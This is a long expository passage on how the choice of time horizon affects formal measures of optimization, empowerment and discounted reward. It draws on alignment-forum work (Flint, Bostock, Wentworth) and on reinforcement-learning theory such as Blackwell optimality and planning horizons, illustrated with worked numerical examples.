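*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) takes another approach to making Flint's definition precise, applying it to a simple artificial world. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell according to how many of its neighbours are alive.

"Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life" distinguishes two ways a run can reach a target, which it calls a property. A run achieves a property if it has that property at some step, and fixes the property if it has it at every step from some point on. A pattern of cells is robust for a property if it achieves the property in all of a chosen set of surroundings. One example is an "eater", a pattern that can absorb a glider (a small pattern that travels across the grid) and return to its original shape. The paper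 counts the eater as an optimizing system and compares it to a ball in a valley. A block of four live cells stays put if nothing touches it, but most collisions destroy it, so the paper compares it to a bottle cap and doesn't count it as an optimizing system.

Neither "achieves" nor "fixes" sets a deadline, and a system that wears out can meet the first condition but not the second. The three-state chain achieves its target with probability 1, because it eventually enters it, but also fails to fix the target with probability 1, because it eventually decays. Krakovna and Kumar note that the two conditions agree for stable properties, which a system never loses once it has them. Adding all the states that a property leads to makes it stable, but for the chain, that means counting "decayed" as part of the target, which defeats the purpose. A more useful condition for systems that wear out would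 be to reach the target by one date and keep it until another.

Wear is easy to overlook in the Game of Life because an undisturbed block never decays. The game is also irreversible, since many different boards lead to an empty one. It can therefore permanently narrow the set of possible states, which an isolated reversible system cannot do. Altair's 2022 post *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* proposes studying grid worlds whose rules can also run backwards, where this limit would apply.

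Even without wear, recovery can be slow. In a comment on Krakovna and Kumar's post, a reader described a pattern surrounded by a wall that would collapse when a glider hit it. Machinery inside would then rebuild the wall, but the reader expected this to take so long that a second glider arriving a million steps later could still destroy the pattern. Whether such a pattern counts as robust therefore depends on how often gliders arrive.

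### What an attractor leaves out

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a review of *The ground of optimization*. She argued that Flint's definition is essentially the standard idea of an attractor, and that it leaves out learning, which she considers essential to agency. In her view, an agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a system that merely has an attractor might steer only one. She added that if "optimization risk" covered everything with an attractor, it would include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although these call for very different solutions.

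Kosoy's objection is mainly to how Flint uses the definition. Flint agrees that goal-directed agents are a narrower class than optimizing systems, but Kosoy complains that he never explains how they differ.

Testing for learning also changes which values of T are informative. Suppose an electrician wires a heating system backwards, so that the "on" signal turns the boiler off. An ordinary thermostat will keep the house cold all winter. A controller that can learn might make the same mistake for the first two days, then detect the error and reverse its signals. The two behave the same after one day, and in a correctly wired house they might never behave differently.

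## How the effect of an action fades or grows with time

A thermostat set to 20 degrees contributes little in a week when the house would have stayed at 20 degrees anyway. To measure a system's contribution, an observer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and both change with time.

Altair's "counterfactual optimization" makes this comparison by subtraction. If x_t is the state that a system reaches t steps after starting in x, then

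Ωcf(x, t) = Ω(x_t|x) − the average of Ω(z_t|z) over a set of starting states z

The first term is the system's relative optimization. The second is the typical change over the same time from other starting states, which might be all possible states or only a sample. Suppose a patient takes a drug for a cold, and the comparison set is untreated patients with the same cold. Everyone starts at 1 bit on a scale of health. By day 3, the treated patient is at 5 bits and the others average 2, so the treated patient has gained 4 bits, of which 3 are counterfactual. By day 14, everyone is at 5 bits. The treated patient's relative optimization is still 4 bits, but the counterfactual score has fallen to 0.

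In *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, Bagiński gets a baseline by putting a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, in charge of the same environment. This gives a separate reference distribution for each step, so

bits at step t = log2(1/p_t)

where p_t is the chance that the reference agent's environment would rank at least as high at step t. Under this measure an effect can also grow, as the orchards' scores did once untended orchards had turned to scrub. Suppose someone paints a wooden fence, while the reference agent leaves its fence bare. If nine in ten bare fences are still sound after a year but only one in 64 after 20 years, a sound painted fence scores about 0.15 bits at first and 6 bits later.

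Neither baseline determines what T should be. Bagiński shows that ranking agents by expected counterfactual optimization amounts to ranking them by their expected score at a fixed future step. The agents all have the same starting state and the same average subtracted, so the subtraction changes how much credit the winner gets but not the ranking.

The baseline also becomes harder to specify as T grows. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because saying how likely an outcome is by default already requires knowing how hard it is to bring about. "Nobody paints the fence" is a reasonable default for the first year. Over 20 years, an owner who skipped the first coat might well have painted the fence in year three, so comparing the painted fence with one that nobody ever paints would give the first coat too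 much credit.

### Following a small disturbance

Bostock proposed a measure on LessWrong in 2022 that needs neither a state ordering nor a reference distribution. It compares three versions of a history:

- w is the actual history.
- x starts with a slightly different value of one variable, such as the temperature of a room, and everything responds as usual.
- y starts with the same slight difference, but the supposed optimizer behaves exactly as it did in w.

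If the optimizer is correcting the disturbance, x should end up closer to w than y does. For a later variable, such as the room's temperature at step n, the measure is

Op = −ln(|x − w| / |y − w|)

in the limit of a very small disturbance. The units are nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A positive score means that the optimizer's response shrinks the disturbance, and a negative score means that it makes the disturbance larger than it would otherwise have been.

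Suppose a thermostat removes 1% of the gap between the room's temperature R and a target of 25 degrees at each step:

R(t+1) = R(t) − 0.01 × (R(t) − 25)

Now start a second room δ degrees warmer. Subtracting one room's equation from the other's shows that the difference between them shrinks by a factor of 0.99 at each step, so after n steps it is 0.99^n × δ. If the second thermostat instead repeats what the first one did, it removes the same number of degrees from both rooms, and the difference stays at δ. Therefore

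Op = −ln(0.99^n) ≈ 0.01 × n

The score is about 1 nat after 100 steps and 10 nats after 1,000. The rate is 0.01 nats per step for any T. This is an improvement on bits per step, which depended on T for the spender and the saver.

Bostock's simulated thermostat also had a one-step delay, which barely changes these figures. Doubling the strength of its correction doubled the score. Adding a very large, regular temperature swing made no difference, because it enters all three histories and cancels out.

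The steady rate comes from assuming that the thermostat can heat or cool without limit. Bostock's second model caps its power. Suppose the thermostat cools a room by at most one degree per unit of time, and eases off only within one degree of its 25-degree target. A room at 35 degrees then takes nine units of time to reach 26. Until then, a slightly warmer room cools at the same speed, so the difference between them doesn't shrink and Op is 0, even though the thermostat is running at full power.

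Bostock gets a more intuitive figure by adding up the reduction in disturbance over many starting temperatures. For a thermostat that changes the temperature by p degrees per unit of time, the total after time t is about 2pt degrees. With p = 1 and t = 10, that is 20 degrees, because the thermostat has had time to bring a room to the target from up to 10 degrees above or below it. Here too, the total grows with time while the rate stays the same.

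In a later summary, *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information*, Bostock points out that the measure is local, so a score at 310 kelvin doesn't depend on what the system would do at 315. The measure therefore can't show how large a disturbance the system could survive, which matters a great deal for Flint's definition. Bostock also notes that a system which doesn't respond to the disturbed variable at all must score 0. A thermostat with a slow sensor would therefore score 0 for any T shorter than the sensor's delay.

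### Stability and chaos

Bostock also tried the measure on the Lorenz system, three linked equations that are a standard example of chaos. For some settings the system isn't chaotic, and its three variables, a, b and c, all settle at zero. Bostock treated a as the supposed optimizer, disturbed the starting value of b, and got negative scores, meaning the disturbance would have died away faster if a had not responded.

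The equations near the stable point explain this result. On its own, b decays at a rate of 1, but a follows b closely and pushes it back up. After five units of time, less than 1% of a disturbance to b remains if a can't respond, and about 37% remains if it can. The score is then about −4 nats, and it falls by about 0.8 more with each unit of time. So a system can move reliably toward a target even though one of its parts is slowing it down, and an observer who looked only at where the variables end up would miss the slowing.

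At a chaotic setting, the scores fluctuated wildly and tended to become negative. Bostock then counted only a's behaviour up to time 10 as the optimizer. He took the result as a good sign, because a limited period of influence should amplify later disturbances by only a limited amount.

In a chaotic system, almost any action eventually has a large effect, but that doesn't mean it steers the system. If small differences double at every step, a nudge of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 steps. To aim the nudge at a particular outcome, an agent would have to know the starting state to within about a millionth. Otherwise the nudge changes the outcome without making the intended one more likely, like an extra shuffle of a pack of cards.

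Measuring the present ten times more precisely would let this agent aim only about three steps further ahead. If it can observe and correct at every step, its task is much easier, because it never has to predict far. So T can be much longer when judging a system that keeps correcting than when judging a single action.

### Why bits are lost over a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proved a general limit on how far the effect of actions can reach. He measures optimization by how much it shifts the probabilities of different states, without ranking them. If P gives the probabilities with the optimizer and R gives the reference probabilities, the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

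D(P‖R) = the sum over all states s of P(s) × log2(P(s)/R(s))

In Wentworth's example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots. Tipping and shaking the box leaves it equally likely to be in any of four, which is a shift of 2 bits.

The theorem concerns a chain in which an optimizer's actions A affect M1, M1 affects M2, and so on. These layers can be snapshots of the world at successive moments. Only the actions have different probabilities under P and R, and everything after them follows the same rules in both cases. Write D(M1) for the divergence at the first layer. Wentworth expands the divergence of two neighbouring layers in two ways:

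D(M1, M2) = D(M1) + D(M2 given M1)

D(M1, M2) = D(M2) + D(M1 given M2)

The last term in the first line is 0, because M1 leads to M2 by the same rule with or without the optimizer. The last term in the second line can't be negative. So D(M1) is at least as large as D(M2), and the same argument applies at every later layer.

For example, placing a marble in the left of two slots is 1 bit of optimization if it would otherwise be equally likely to be in either. If vibration has a 10% chance each hour of moving the marble to the other slot, 0.53 bits remain after one hour, 0.32 after two and 0.008 after ten.

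The fence's score could still rise from 0.15 bits to 6 because log2(1/p_t) counts only how unlikely it is to do at least this well, whereas the divergence counts every difference from the reference, including paint on a fence that would have been sound without it. If a system is certain to reach an outcome at least that good, its score at step t can't exceed the divergence at step t, which in turn can't exceed the divergence in the original actions. So the divergence was already at least 6 bits when the painter finished, although the score took 20 years to reach that level.

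Someone commenting on the proof gave the example of a player who has an hour in an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. The player can enter 36 million bits in that time, so any result they can bring about must have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 under random inputs. A reader objected that the natural default is a player who presses nothing. In that case, the divergence could be arbitrarily large and we would learn little from the limit.

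Another reader described sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then reshapes the world. The code is short enough that someone might conceivably type it by chance, so the sender has used few bits despite the vast effect. Someone replied that this was correct, but that the sender would need to supply more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims for.

A system that keeps acting can gain bits without contradicting the theorem. Suppose someone checks the two-slot marble every hour and puts it back on the left. The later steps then follow different rules with and without the optimizer, so the theorem no longer applies. Just before each check, the marble still has 0.53 bits, however many hours have passed. If A includes all the checks, the theorem applies again and limits the result to the bits in all of them together. For the player, that limit rises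 by 10,000 bits every second. Extending T may therefore add bits while a system is still acting, but once it has stopped, the divergence can only stay level or fall.

### What an agent could still bring about

Measures of this kind describe the effect of what a system did. "Empowerment" describes how much an agent could affect its future, whether or not it chooses to. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced the idea in 2005. They treat an agent's actions as a message and its later state as the signal that arrives. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

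E_n(s) = the maximum of I(A_n; S_n | s) over all ways of choosing A_n

Here A_n is a sequence of n actions, S_n is the state after them, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that seeing S_n reveals about A_n. If the result of each action is certain, the formula reduces to log2 of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

A small grid shows how n changes the ranking of states. The grid is a room of three by three cells, with a corridor of 20 cells leading off the middle of one side. At each step, the agent can stay put or move up, down, left or right. The table gives the number of cells the agent can reach and, in brackets, its empowerment in bits.

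| Steps (n) | Centre of the room | Tenth corridor cell | Far end of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (2.3) | 3 (1.6) | 2 (1.0) |
| 5 | 13 (3.7) | 11 (3.5) | 6 (2.6) |
| 10 | 18 (4.2) | 21 (4.4) | 11 (3.5) |
| 23 | 29 (4.9) | 29 (4.9) | 29 (4.9) |

The centre of the room has the highest empowerment for short horizons because it is open on all sides. The tenth corridor cell matches it at seven steps and then exceeds it. By 23 steps, the agent can reach all 29 cells from anywhere, so every position has the same empowerment.

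Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), describe how empowerment in a maze depends on the time horizon. One-step empowerment takes only five values and reflects only the agent's immediate surroundings. With a very long horizon, the agent can reach everything, so every state has the same empowerment. They also warn that something just beyond the horizon could completely change which states look best.

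Some differences remain however long the horizon is. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with three states, one of which the agent can never leave. That state's empowerment is 0 at every horizon, because every sequence of actions leads to the same result. If the grid had a pit with no way out, the pit would score 0 in every row of the table. So a long horizon still shows differences that the agent can't undo, even though it hides those that the agent has time to undo. This makes it a reasonable choice for someone worried about irreversible mistakes.

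*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticizes empowerment for requiring "an arbitrary choice of horizon". In its example, an agent can choose an intermediate state independently of its final one, and empowerment measured only at the final state misses the intermediate choice. The paper argues instead for a measure based on how much reward an agent could obtain across many possible goals.

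Counting the whole trajectory would deal with the intermediate choice, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does this. It also lets the agent respond to what it observes, whereas the original definition fixes all n actions in advance. The result is always at least as large as the original measure. But the paper reports it in bits per window of T steps, so someone still has to choose the window. In the grid, every cell offers at least two different next positions, so a window of T steps always allows at least T bits, and the total keeps growing as the window gets longer.

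*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed n with a random stopping time whose average length depends on the discount factor γ. In a test on a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, both the doorway and the centres of the rooms had high empowerment with γ = 0.5, which corresponds to looking about one step ahead on average. With γ = 0.95, or about 19 steps, empowerment was highest around the doorway. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also uses discounting to balance an agent's control over short and long horizons. Both approaches avoid a sharp cut-off but still require choosing γ.

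In practice, computing power often limits n. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of actions, and each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9.8 million of ten. A published value for a small n may therefore reflect the researchers' computing limits more than any natural timescale of the agent.

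*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, 2025) reports a proof that an agent's capacity to adapt to events can also be in tension with its capacity to steer them. A thermostat gets credit under Bostock's measure because the room's temperature determines what it does. Empowerment instead depends on how many different futures an agent's own choices could produce.

Some evidence suggests that empowerment tracks useful abilities. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song et al., 2025) estimates it for AI systems that act through text, and its abstract reports a strong correlation with average task performance. Ji and colleagues prove a more limited link. In worlds with a finite number of states and rewards that don't favour any state in advance, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average benefit from choosing what to do after learning the goal.

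That guarantee fails in continuous worlds. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which an agent can produce any number of distinguishable results within a tiny region. The agent's empowerment has no upper limit, but if rewards vary smoothly from place to place, every result is worth almost the same. High n-step empowerment therefore doesn't show that anything the agent could do within n steps would make a worthwhile difference.

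## Counting every future moment: discounting and long-run averages

An observer who doesn't want to single out one date can count every date and give the later ones less weight. The usual way to do this is exponential discounting. If a system earns a reward of r_t at step t, its discounted total is

V = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + ...

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The rewards could be money, fruit or bits of optimization.

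The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the usual definition of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Rewards after that still count, because the share of the weight beyond the first n steps is γ^n, which is about 37% at n = 100. The first 300 steps cover about 95% of the weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) instead defines the effective horizon as the time within which half of the weight falls, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

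The choice of γ can change which option ranks higher, just as the choice of T can. For example, a reward of 3 units after 10 steps has a discounted value of 3γ^10, so it beats a reward of 1 unit now only if γ is above about 0.896.

Even within the effective horizon, a larger reward can be worth less after discounting than a smaller, earlier one. Suppose the spender's orchard gives a single harvest worth 4 at step 10, and the saver's gives one worth 8 at step 100. At γ = 0.99, the saver's harvest arrives just as the effective horizon ends, but the spender's has the higher discounted value, 3.6 to 2.9. At γ = 0.995, the saver's is higher, 4.8 to 3.8.

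The timescale set by γ also depends on the length of a step. If a controller acts once a second, γ = 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of 100 seconds. If an engineer upgrades it to act ten times a second and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to 10 seconds. To keep the same discount rate per second, the engineer would have to raise γ to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999.

### Agents that reverse their own plans

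Under exponential discounting, unlike under most alternatives, the weight of day 32 is always γ² times the weight of day 30, whether the agent looks ahead from day 0 or day 29. An agent that prefers the later of two rewards now will therefore still prefer it when the earlier one is close.

Suppose an agent instead gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1+d). It can have 2 units on day 30 or 3 units on day 32. On day 0 these are worth 2/31 and 3/33, or about 0.065 and 0.091, so it plans to wait. On day 30 they are worth 2 and 1, so it takes the 2 units, even though the rewards are the same and it has learned nothing new. Non-exponential weights on delay lead to inconsistent plans, a result Hutter credits partly to a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz.

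An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead has the same problem. Hutter's example is a prize that can be collected only once and is worth (k−1)/k at step k, so its value rises slowly towards 1. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one waits at step 10, because the prize is worth 0.9 then and about 0.909 at step 11. The same comparison favours waiting at every later step, so the agent always plans to collect the prize at the next step and never does.

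*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) cites Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter for the general point that a sliding window of fixed length is time-inconsistent, but a fixed lifetime is consistent. An agent that cares about everything up to step 1,000 and nothing afterwards has less time left at each step, but the relative weights of the remaining steps stay the same. The paper attributes inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. An agent that predicted them correctly might lock away the 2 units on day 0.

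So weights don't have to be exponential to be consistent. They can follow almost any pattern if each weight is assigned to a date rather than to a delay, and the agent keeps using the same weights as it ages. Hutter compares several such patterns. The table shows how far ahead an agent must look, at two different ages, to cover half of the remaining weight.

| Weight of step k | At step 100 | At step 500 |
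|---|---|---|
| Equal up to step 1,000, then zero | 451 steps | 251 steps |
| 0.99^k | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about 10,000 steps | about 250,000 steps |

Hutter finds the third pattern appealing because the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so nobody has to choose a timescale in advance. He suggests people may be similar, since someone aged k years seldom plans for more than the next k years. A growing horizon also helps with learning. For any fixed γ below 1, an agent choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts may settle permanently on a worse one, because it expects to lose more by testing the others than it would gain within its horizon.

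With this pattern, an observer chooses a starting date instead of a timescale. Someone judging the loss-making company from the previous examples could start counting when it was founded or when its current managers arrived. If the managers arrived in year 20, then in year 25 half of the remaining weight would fall within the next 25 years when counting from the founding, but within the next five when counting from their arrival.

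### Averages over an endless future

Another way to avoid choosing γ is to count every step equally and take the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. Like the long-run growth rates biologists calculate for populations, this average describes a system's eventual behavior and leaves out how it gets there. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that it ignores any reward gathered in a finite time. A factory that produces nothing for a million days and then one car a day forever has the same average as one that makes a car a day from the start.

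Every orchard, fridge and company that eventually stops for good has a long-run average of zero, so this criterion can't rank them at all.

Taking the limit can also produce strange behaviour. If an agent with a known lifetime of m steps faces Hutter's growing prize, it should collect it at step m. The wait grows with m, and an agent that follows the limiting rule never collects anything, which is why Hutter calls immortal agents lazy. Discounting prevents this. At γ = 0.99, the best time to collect is step 10 or step 11, which are equally good.

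A long-run average does not always exist. Suppose a business has one good year, two bad years, four good years, eight bad years, and so on, with each spell twice as long as the one before. If good years score 1 and bad years 0, the average to date keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so the result depends on when an observer stops measuring, however long they wait.

When the average reward converges, the choice of weights may matter less than one would expect. Hutter considers the discounted value of future rewards divided by the total remaining weight. He proves that if this value has a limit as the starting date moves later, and the average reward also has a limit, then the two limits are equal. This holds for any bounded rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. The result doesn't apply if only one limit exists. For example, if rewards alternate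 between 1 and 0, the average tends to 0.5, but this discounted value at γ = 0.99 keeps alternating between about 0.497 and 0.503.

The overtaking criterion, which economists use to compare endless plans, is more sensitive to early rewards. It ranks one plan above another if, from some date onwards, the first plan's running total is always higher. By this criterion, the factory that starts at once is better because it stays a million cars ahead forever.

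This criterion leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose one shop earns 1 unit on day 1 and then 2 units on days 3, 5, 7 and so on, while a second shop earns 2 units on every even day. The running totals are:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Second shop | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The lead changes every day, so neither shop overtakes the other for good. Their long-run averages are also equal, at 1 unit a day.

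Discounting does distinguish between the two shops. Subtracting the second shop's discounted total from the first's gives (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is positive for every γ below 1, so the first shop is always slightly better. Its advantage shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

### One policy for every γ close to 1

The statistician David Blackwell turned this kind of agreement into a criterion in 1962. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ between some threshold and 1. Someone who wants to be patient but can't say exactly how patient could choose this policy without choosing γ.

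Blackwell proved that such a policy exists in every finite Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is a model of repeated choice in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. "Finite" means that it has finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof:

1. For any fixed policy, the discounted total from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
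2. The difference between two policies' totals is therefore also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, and some policy of this kind is always optimal. So there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two of them change places.
4. Any policy that is best just above that value stays best all the way up to 1.

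Hutter's growing prize shows why it matters whether the number of states is finite. The prize's value depends on the step number, so the problem has infinitely many states. The best time to collect it is at about step 1/√(1−γ), which is step 10 at γ = 0.99 and step 100 at γ = 0.9999. This time keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for every γ near 1.

Before the last crossing, the ranking can change in either direction. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément and Petrik, a landowner can sell a plot for 1 unit now, or quarry it, which earns 6 units after one year but costs 8 for the clean-up a year later. Quarrying is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, so very impatient and fairly patient owners sell, while those in between quarry. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that two policies can switch rank any number of times, at any chosen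 values of γ. A ranking that holds at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 therefore may not hold at 0.7.

### How close to 1 is close enough

An MDP's Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor γ above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. It can be higher than the γ from which the Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's full example, a third option is as good as selling at γ = 3/4 and worse at every other γ. A program that solved the problem at 3/4 might return this option, so the threshold is 3/4, even though selling is optimal from 1/2 upwards.

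No single threshold works for all problems. Given a choice between 1 unit now and 2 units after n steps, waiting is better once γ exceeds 2^(−1/n), which is 0.933 for n = 10 and 0.9993 for n = 1,000. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that for any finite set of tasks, a γ above the highest of their thresholds works for all of them. This helps only if someone can find an upper bound for each threshold.

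Recent work has greatly improved these limits. For MDPs with three states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities that are all multiples of a half, Grand-Clément and Petrik's general formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only if γ is within about 10^−27 of 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues prove in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) that any γ above 0.99 is enough for these MDPs.

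For larger problems the threshold can still be extremely close to 1, and a better proof cannot lower it. Allamigeon and colleagues give a simple example with one decision. A player can do nothing, or give up 1 unit of reward for a one-in-ten chance of passing the first of ten gates. Each later gate also has a one-in-ten chance, and any failure sends the player back to the start. After the tenth gate, the player receives 1 unit of reward per step forever. Trying the first gate is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is longer than about 10^10 steps, which is more than 300 years at one step per second, even though the model has just 11 states.

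A Blackwell-optimal player keeps paying, which seems wrong for anyone whose life, budget or equipment will run out first. Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality for environments with no natural or known discount factor. But most real systems have at least a rough limit on how long they will last, and the gates example shows how badly a policy can do if it ignores that limit.

A shorter effective horizon is enough if the goal is only the best long-run average, rather than Blackwell optimality. For a game with 50 states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, one of Allamigeon and colleagues' bounds guarantees the best long-run average with an effective horizon of about 83,000 steps. Their general formula for Blackwell optimality gives about 10^15 steps for the same game.

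Setting γ as close to 1 as possible isn't safe either. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a γ too close to 1 may produce a policy that is best only by a weaker criterion, such as average reward. In the example of the two shops, if 1−γ is one billionth, each shop's total is about a billion, and the totals differ by about half a billionth. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, too few to register that difference.

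### A measure that leaves the horizon to the environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence appears to avoid the choice of γ altogether. They define an agent's intelligence by how much reward it can obtain across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) gives the formula as

Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

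Here π is the agent, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent obtains in μ. V has no discount factor. Instead, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which presents an early version of the measure, explains the reasoning for capping total reward instead of discounting it. Exponential discounting keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite, but it also expresses a preference for some times over others. A cap keeps the sum finite too, and leaves the time preference to be built into each environment's rewards. One environment might give most of its reward within ten steps and another only after a million. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the main statement of the measure, mentions exponential discounting as one simple way for an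 environment to stay under the cap.

The measure still gives some horizons more weight than others. For example, some environments differ only in the step n at which they give a reward of 1. A program for one of these has to specify n, which takes about 20 bits for a typical number around a million. That environment therefore gets roughly a millionth of the weight of one with a very simple n. But 10^100 has a short description, so a delay of exactly 10^100 steps may count for more than a delay of 739,183 steps. Nobody would choose these weights to reflect how much each delay matters. They also depend on the programming language used to measure K, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls "highly nontrivial".

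A cap on total reward seems natural for a game such as chess, but one might object that the real universe need not obey it. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. They think the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent, and the cap would belong to this system. If so, the horizon is part of the goal, and an observer who wants to score a real agent must specify the goal and its time preference.

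### When a shorter planning horizon does better

So far the same γ has set both the evaluation horizon and the planning horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give each its own γ. With a perfect model of the world and unlimited computing power, an agent can't do better than to plan with the evaluation γ. Jiang and colleagues show that a different planning γ can work better when the agent has to estimate its model from data.

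In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions, and judged every policy at γ = 0.99. For each MDP, they simulated collecting between 5 and 50 short runs of experience, estimated a model from them, and planned in that model with γ set to various values from 0 to 0.99. On average, the planning γ that performed best on the true MDP was between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with 100 for the evaluation. The best planning γ rose with more data.

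Their explanation is that a shorter planning horizon prevents overfitting, the mistake of fitting a rule to accidents in the data. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its estimates of what happens next can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, the number can grow from one to at least 256 out of 1,024. The more policies an agent can choose from, the more likely one of them is to look good only because of a fluke in a small sample.

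Jiang and colleagues also prove that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first limits the loss from shortsightedness and falls to zero as the planning γ approaches the evaluation γ. The second limits the loss from the inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data but contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which grows 100-fold when the planning γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Together, the terms explain why an intermediate planning γ tends to be best, but the limit is too loose to use for choosing one. With 20 observations of each action in each state, at γ = 0.9, it exceeds the largest loss possible for any policy.

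The same pattern appeared in a test with an accurate simulator but limited computing time. The planner, UCT, samples possible futures from the current state, so its estimates are rough when it takes few samples. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, yet an intermediate search depth of under 20 steps gave the highest reward. The best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

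An agent can choose its planning γ by cross-validation, planning with one part of its data and testing the result on a model built from the rest. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. They warn that the method can favour shortsighted policies when the test data are scarce, because a model built from few observations contains less randomness than the real world.

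The random MDPs probably make short horizons look better than they would in many real problems. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly, and even an agent with a perfect model gains little by looking far ahead. By contrast, the full cost of the landowner's quarry arrives two years later. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a follow-up by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, considers accurate models and identifies features of the rewards and state transitions that limit how much an agent can lose by planning over a short horizon. Other researchers have since let the planning horizon vary from state to state, so that an agent looks further ahead where its model is more reliable.

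An agent that looks only three steps ahead may therefore be the best available optimizer over a hundred steps, and anyone who infers γ from its behaviour may recover the value it plans with rather than the one its designers care about. These results don't justify judging agents over shorter periods, since Jiang and colleagues kept the evaluation γ at 0.99 throughout.

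## Inferring a goal when the horizon is unknown

An observer usually has to infer an agent's planning γ from its behaviour, and often its goal as well. Different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. For example, a dog that walks past a bowl of food may want something further on, or it may just dislike the food.

### A planner and a myopic agent that act alike

Consider an agent that plans with discount factor γ and earns a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

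Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′))

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the highest Q available there. The planner always takes the action with the highest Q. Now take a myopic agent, which has γ = 0, and give it a different immediate reward:

r′(s, a) = Q(s, a)

The myopic agent takes the action with the highest r′, which is also the action with the highest Q. The two agents therefore behave identically in every state if they break ties the same way.

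For example, an agent stands in a corridor with a snack worth 1 a single step to its left and a treasure worth 10 three steps to its right. The run ends when it takes either one. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1. Going right is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, because the treasure arrives on the third step and the first two steps earn nothing. The same calculation gives the long-run value of each move further along:

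| Position | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 8.1 |
| One step right of the start | 7.29 | 9 |
| Two steps right of the start | 8.1 | 10 |

The planner goes right every time. So does a myopic agent that receives the numbers in the table as immediate rewards. Someone watching couldn't tell whether the agent was heading for the treasure or getting a reward for each step to the right.

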